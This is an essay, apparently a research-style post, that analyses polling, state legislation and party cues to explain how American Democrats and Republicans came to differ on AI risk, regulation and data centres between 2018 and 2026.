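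Control of the White House can't fully explain the partisan divide either, because the pattern was different in Trump's first term. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed Americans in 2018 and found that Democrats supported developing AI more than Republicans did. The open alliance between the president and much of the industry was new in 2025. In Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

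### China and data centres

Trump says he opposes a slowdown because it would give China an advantage. Politico found that 63 per cent of Americans see a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but that they are split on whether to risk falling behind to prevent it (quoted in Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump voters were especially likely to prioritise keeping the lead. AP-NORC likewise found Republicans more likely than Democrats to call competition with China highly important.

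Two people can therefore agree about every danger and still want different policies, without either being wrong about AI. Suppose both think that a pause would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 per cent to 8, and would raise the chance that China takes the lead by 20 percentage points. One thinks a Chinese lead would be a twentieth as bad as the catastrophe, so to her the extra 20 points are as bad as one point of catastrophe risk. The pause removes two points, so she supports it. The other thinks a Chinese lead would be a fifth as bad, so to him the extra 20 points are as bad as four points of catastrophe risk, and he opposes the pause.

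This disagreement was less visible two years ago. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a careful, controlled approach and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that 75 per cent of each party chose the careful approach. The wording may have made that approach easier for Republicans to support, because it described it as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries. When Fox News asked voters a plainer version of the question in December 2025, eight in ten still preferred care to staying ahead of countries like China, but Democrats were more likely to do so than Republicans.

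Republicans have moved the other way on data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. Annenberg surveyed mostly the same people in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 39 to 54 per cent among Republicans and from 57 to 69 per cent among Democrats, even though Trump supported the industry throughout. But people object to data centres because of electricity bills, noise and water use, so a Republican who opposes one hasn't necessarily changed his mind about the risk of extinction from AI.

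### How an issue acquires sides

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied how a nonpartisan issue becomes partisan, using AI as their case. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and followed several state bills from 2019 to 2022. They looked for four things that can set the parties against each other: how politicians describe the problem, what remedy they propose, who testifies, and which older area of policy the bill falls under.

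In Idaho in 2019, a Republican legislator proposed a law on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. His bill originally required proof that such tools were free of bias. Other Republicans denied that there was any racial bias to correct, so he dropped that requirement and kept one that let the public inspect how the tools work. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously. The bail industry had helped to write it, because the industry would lose customers if software freed more defendants.

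In 2019, Illinois passed a law with support from both parties that required employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. A group of Republicans voted against a 2021 amendment that required some of those employers to report applicants' race. In Colorado, insurers and civil rights groups took opposite sides on a 2021 bill about discrimination in insurance pricing, which passed on a party-line vote. The next year, a stricter bill on facial recognition won some Republican votes. Six academics had testified for it, and the police and other users of the technology were divided.

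Legislators in the survey also agreed more about the problem than about the remedy. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But 67 per cent of the Democrats wanted formal regulation, compared with 38 per cent of the Republicans, whose party distrusted regulation long before it had views on AI. Only about 2 per cent of invited legislators took part, and the questions were about harms such as bias and lost privacy, not extinction. Even so, Jacobson and colleagues show that the parties could agree about a danger and disagree about the remedy well before Trump and the AI companies became allies.

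Most voters do not follow state bills, and many rely on party cues, which are signals from a party's leaders about what its supporters should think on an issue. In January 2017 the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested the effect of these cues using Trump, who had at various times taken both sides of many issues. They told some people that he supported the liberal position on an issue such as the minimum wage, and others that he supported the conservative one. Republicans tended to move towards whichever position they heard he held, and the least informed moved most.

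The same design would work well for AI. Researchers could tell a random half of their subjects that Trump opposes slowing AI down, then ask everyone whether they favour a pause and how likely AI is to destroy humanity. If the cue made Republicans more hostile to a pause without lowering their estimate of the danger, it would be affecting only their view of policy. If it lowered that estimate too, the signalling theory would have its first direct support. The study could also test whether some Democrats favour a pause because Trump opposes one.

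### Republicans who disagree with Trump

Republican leaders clearly oppose state regulation of AI, but many other Republicans disagree with them. In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's main budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Tech Brew (2025) connects the defeat to a wider quarrel between the party's populists and its Silicon Valley supporters.

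The vote overstated how united senators were against the ban. Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who had championed it, voted to remove it once he had lost. Those who really opposed it had many reasons, including child safety and the right of states to make their own laws, and few mentioned extinction. In September, after the vote, a Republican congressman, Michael Baumgartner, introduced a bill for a temporary ban, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025).

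Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has gone further than most Democrats on AI regulation. In September 2025 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a law that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems for government testing before release, including tests for loss of human control.

The bills of 2026 are less evenly split between the parties. As Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), two of the three main proposals to regulate the most advanced AI come from the Democrats Lori Trahan, in the House, and Adam Schiff, in the Senate. The third is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, and the Democrat Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Trump rejected the idea because he wants America to lead the AI race.

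Republican voters are closer to Hawley than to Trump on AI. *Poll* (2026), a report on a Politico survey, found that in May 2026 only 13 per cent of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, while about three in four wanted strict rules or at least broad principles for companies. *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters that September, found that 73 per cent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, but only 28 per cent thought that Trump did. It also found that 77 per cent of Republicans approved of Trump's job performance, but only 40 per cent approved of his handling of AI, with most of the rest unsure.

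### Is concern about AI a political signal?

If people express concern about AI mainly to show their loyalties, three things should follow. Their answers to questions about AI should change when their party's leaders change position or gain power. Other people should be able to tell from those answers which party someone supports. The party gap should also appear in beliefs about extinction as well as in opinions of policies and companies.

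The data fit the first prediction fairly well. Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions on whether they trust the government to regulate AI, and opinions of OpenAI split along party lines within two years. But Republican opposition to data centres rose 15 points against the president's position, and a large majority of Republicans favour safety over innovation, which also goes against his position.

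The second prediction can be checked with the figures already given. Suppose a stranger is equally likely to be a Democrat or a Republican, and she gives one of the answers below. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she is a Democrat becomes:

| What she says | Chance she is a Democrat |
|---|---|
| AI is almost certain to destroy humanity | 50% |
| There is at least a moderate risk that it will | 54% |
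| AI companies should pause | 57% |
| The government has regulated AI too little | 58% |
| She disapproves of Trump's handling of AI | 83% |

Only the last answer is a good guide to how someone votes, and it is mostly about Trump. Talking about extinction would be a poor way to signal that one is a Democrat, because listeners would learn almost nothing about the speaker's vote. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, which is too many for the concern to distinguish Democrats from Republicans. Voicing this concern may reveal more about a speaker in a narrower setting, such as a technology conference or an argument on X, where listeners know what sort of person usually voices it.

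Voters also don't seem to know where the parties stand on AI. In July 2026, 51 per cent of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. In an NBC News poll covered by The Greek Courier (2026) in March, 20 per cent said the Republicans were better at handling AI and 19 per cent said the Democrats were. A third said neither was good at it, and 24 per cent said they were about the same. Democratic leaders had given their voters little guidance. As late as December 2025, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries avoided taking a position on banning state AI laws.

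The evidence on the third prediction is mixed. In 2023 Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about extinction, and in 2026 Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to be almost certain of it. The ten-point gap in the share who see at least a moderate risk fits the signalling theory better, as would a wider gap in future polls that ask the same question. But 60 per cent of Trump voters see at least a moderate risk after a year in which the president argued against slowing AI down, and loyalty to him doesn't explain why.

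Polls about extinction need careful reading for another reason. Jain (2026), in *NEW POLL*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not name AI. Many of them may have agreed to something alarming on a questionnaire without much thought, or may believe it but think that no politician can help. Either way, their answers seem too casual to be a badge of identity, which people usually display and defend.

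The theory can also be used to explain falling concern. Between 2023 and 2025, while AI systems were improving quickly, the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited about AI fell by nine points. A critic could say that calm had become the way to show loyalty to a president who likes the industry. Republicans might equally have got used to chatbots and found them less troubling than they expected. We can't tell from the party figures which explanation is right, or why concern rose among Democrats.

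### What a party gap can and cannot show

A wide and lasting gap between the parties would not show that either was biased. Democrats and Republicans start from different beliefs about government, business and China, which can look like bias even when everyone reasons well. Their circumstances also differ. In Annenberg's survey from early 2026, 35 per cent of Democrats but only 21 per cent of Republicans were worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI, and both groups may be judging their own risk accurately.

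A gap between parties can also change when people leave a party, even if nobody changes their mind about AI. If 59 of 100 Republicans were more concerned than excited in 2023, and ten of those 59 then stopped calling themselves Republicans, 49 of the remaining 90, or 54 per cent, would be concerned. That would account for about half the fall Pew recorded. Researchers can rule this out only by following the same people over time and grouping them by the party they started with.

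Some voters take their opinions on AI from politicians, which is often sensible. Like the senator who can't evaluate a training method herself, they have to rely on somebody, and a politician who shares their values is a reasonable choice if he has good advisers. Little and Nunnari found that voters seemed to use endorsements as information in this way. But the voters' agreement adds almost nothing to the evidence. If 30 million people oppose a pause because Trump does, they count as one opinion, and its value depends on how well he understands AI.

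Cue-taking is therefore a reason to ignore polls when estimating how dangerous AI is, whichever way they lean, but not a reason to lower the estimate. Democrats replaced Republicans as the more worried party between 2023 and 2026, while the argument about instrumental convergence did not change.
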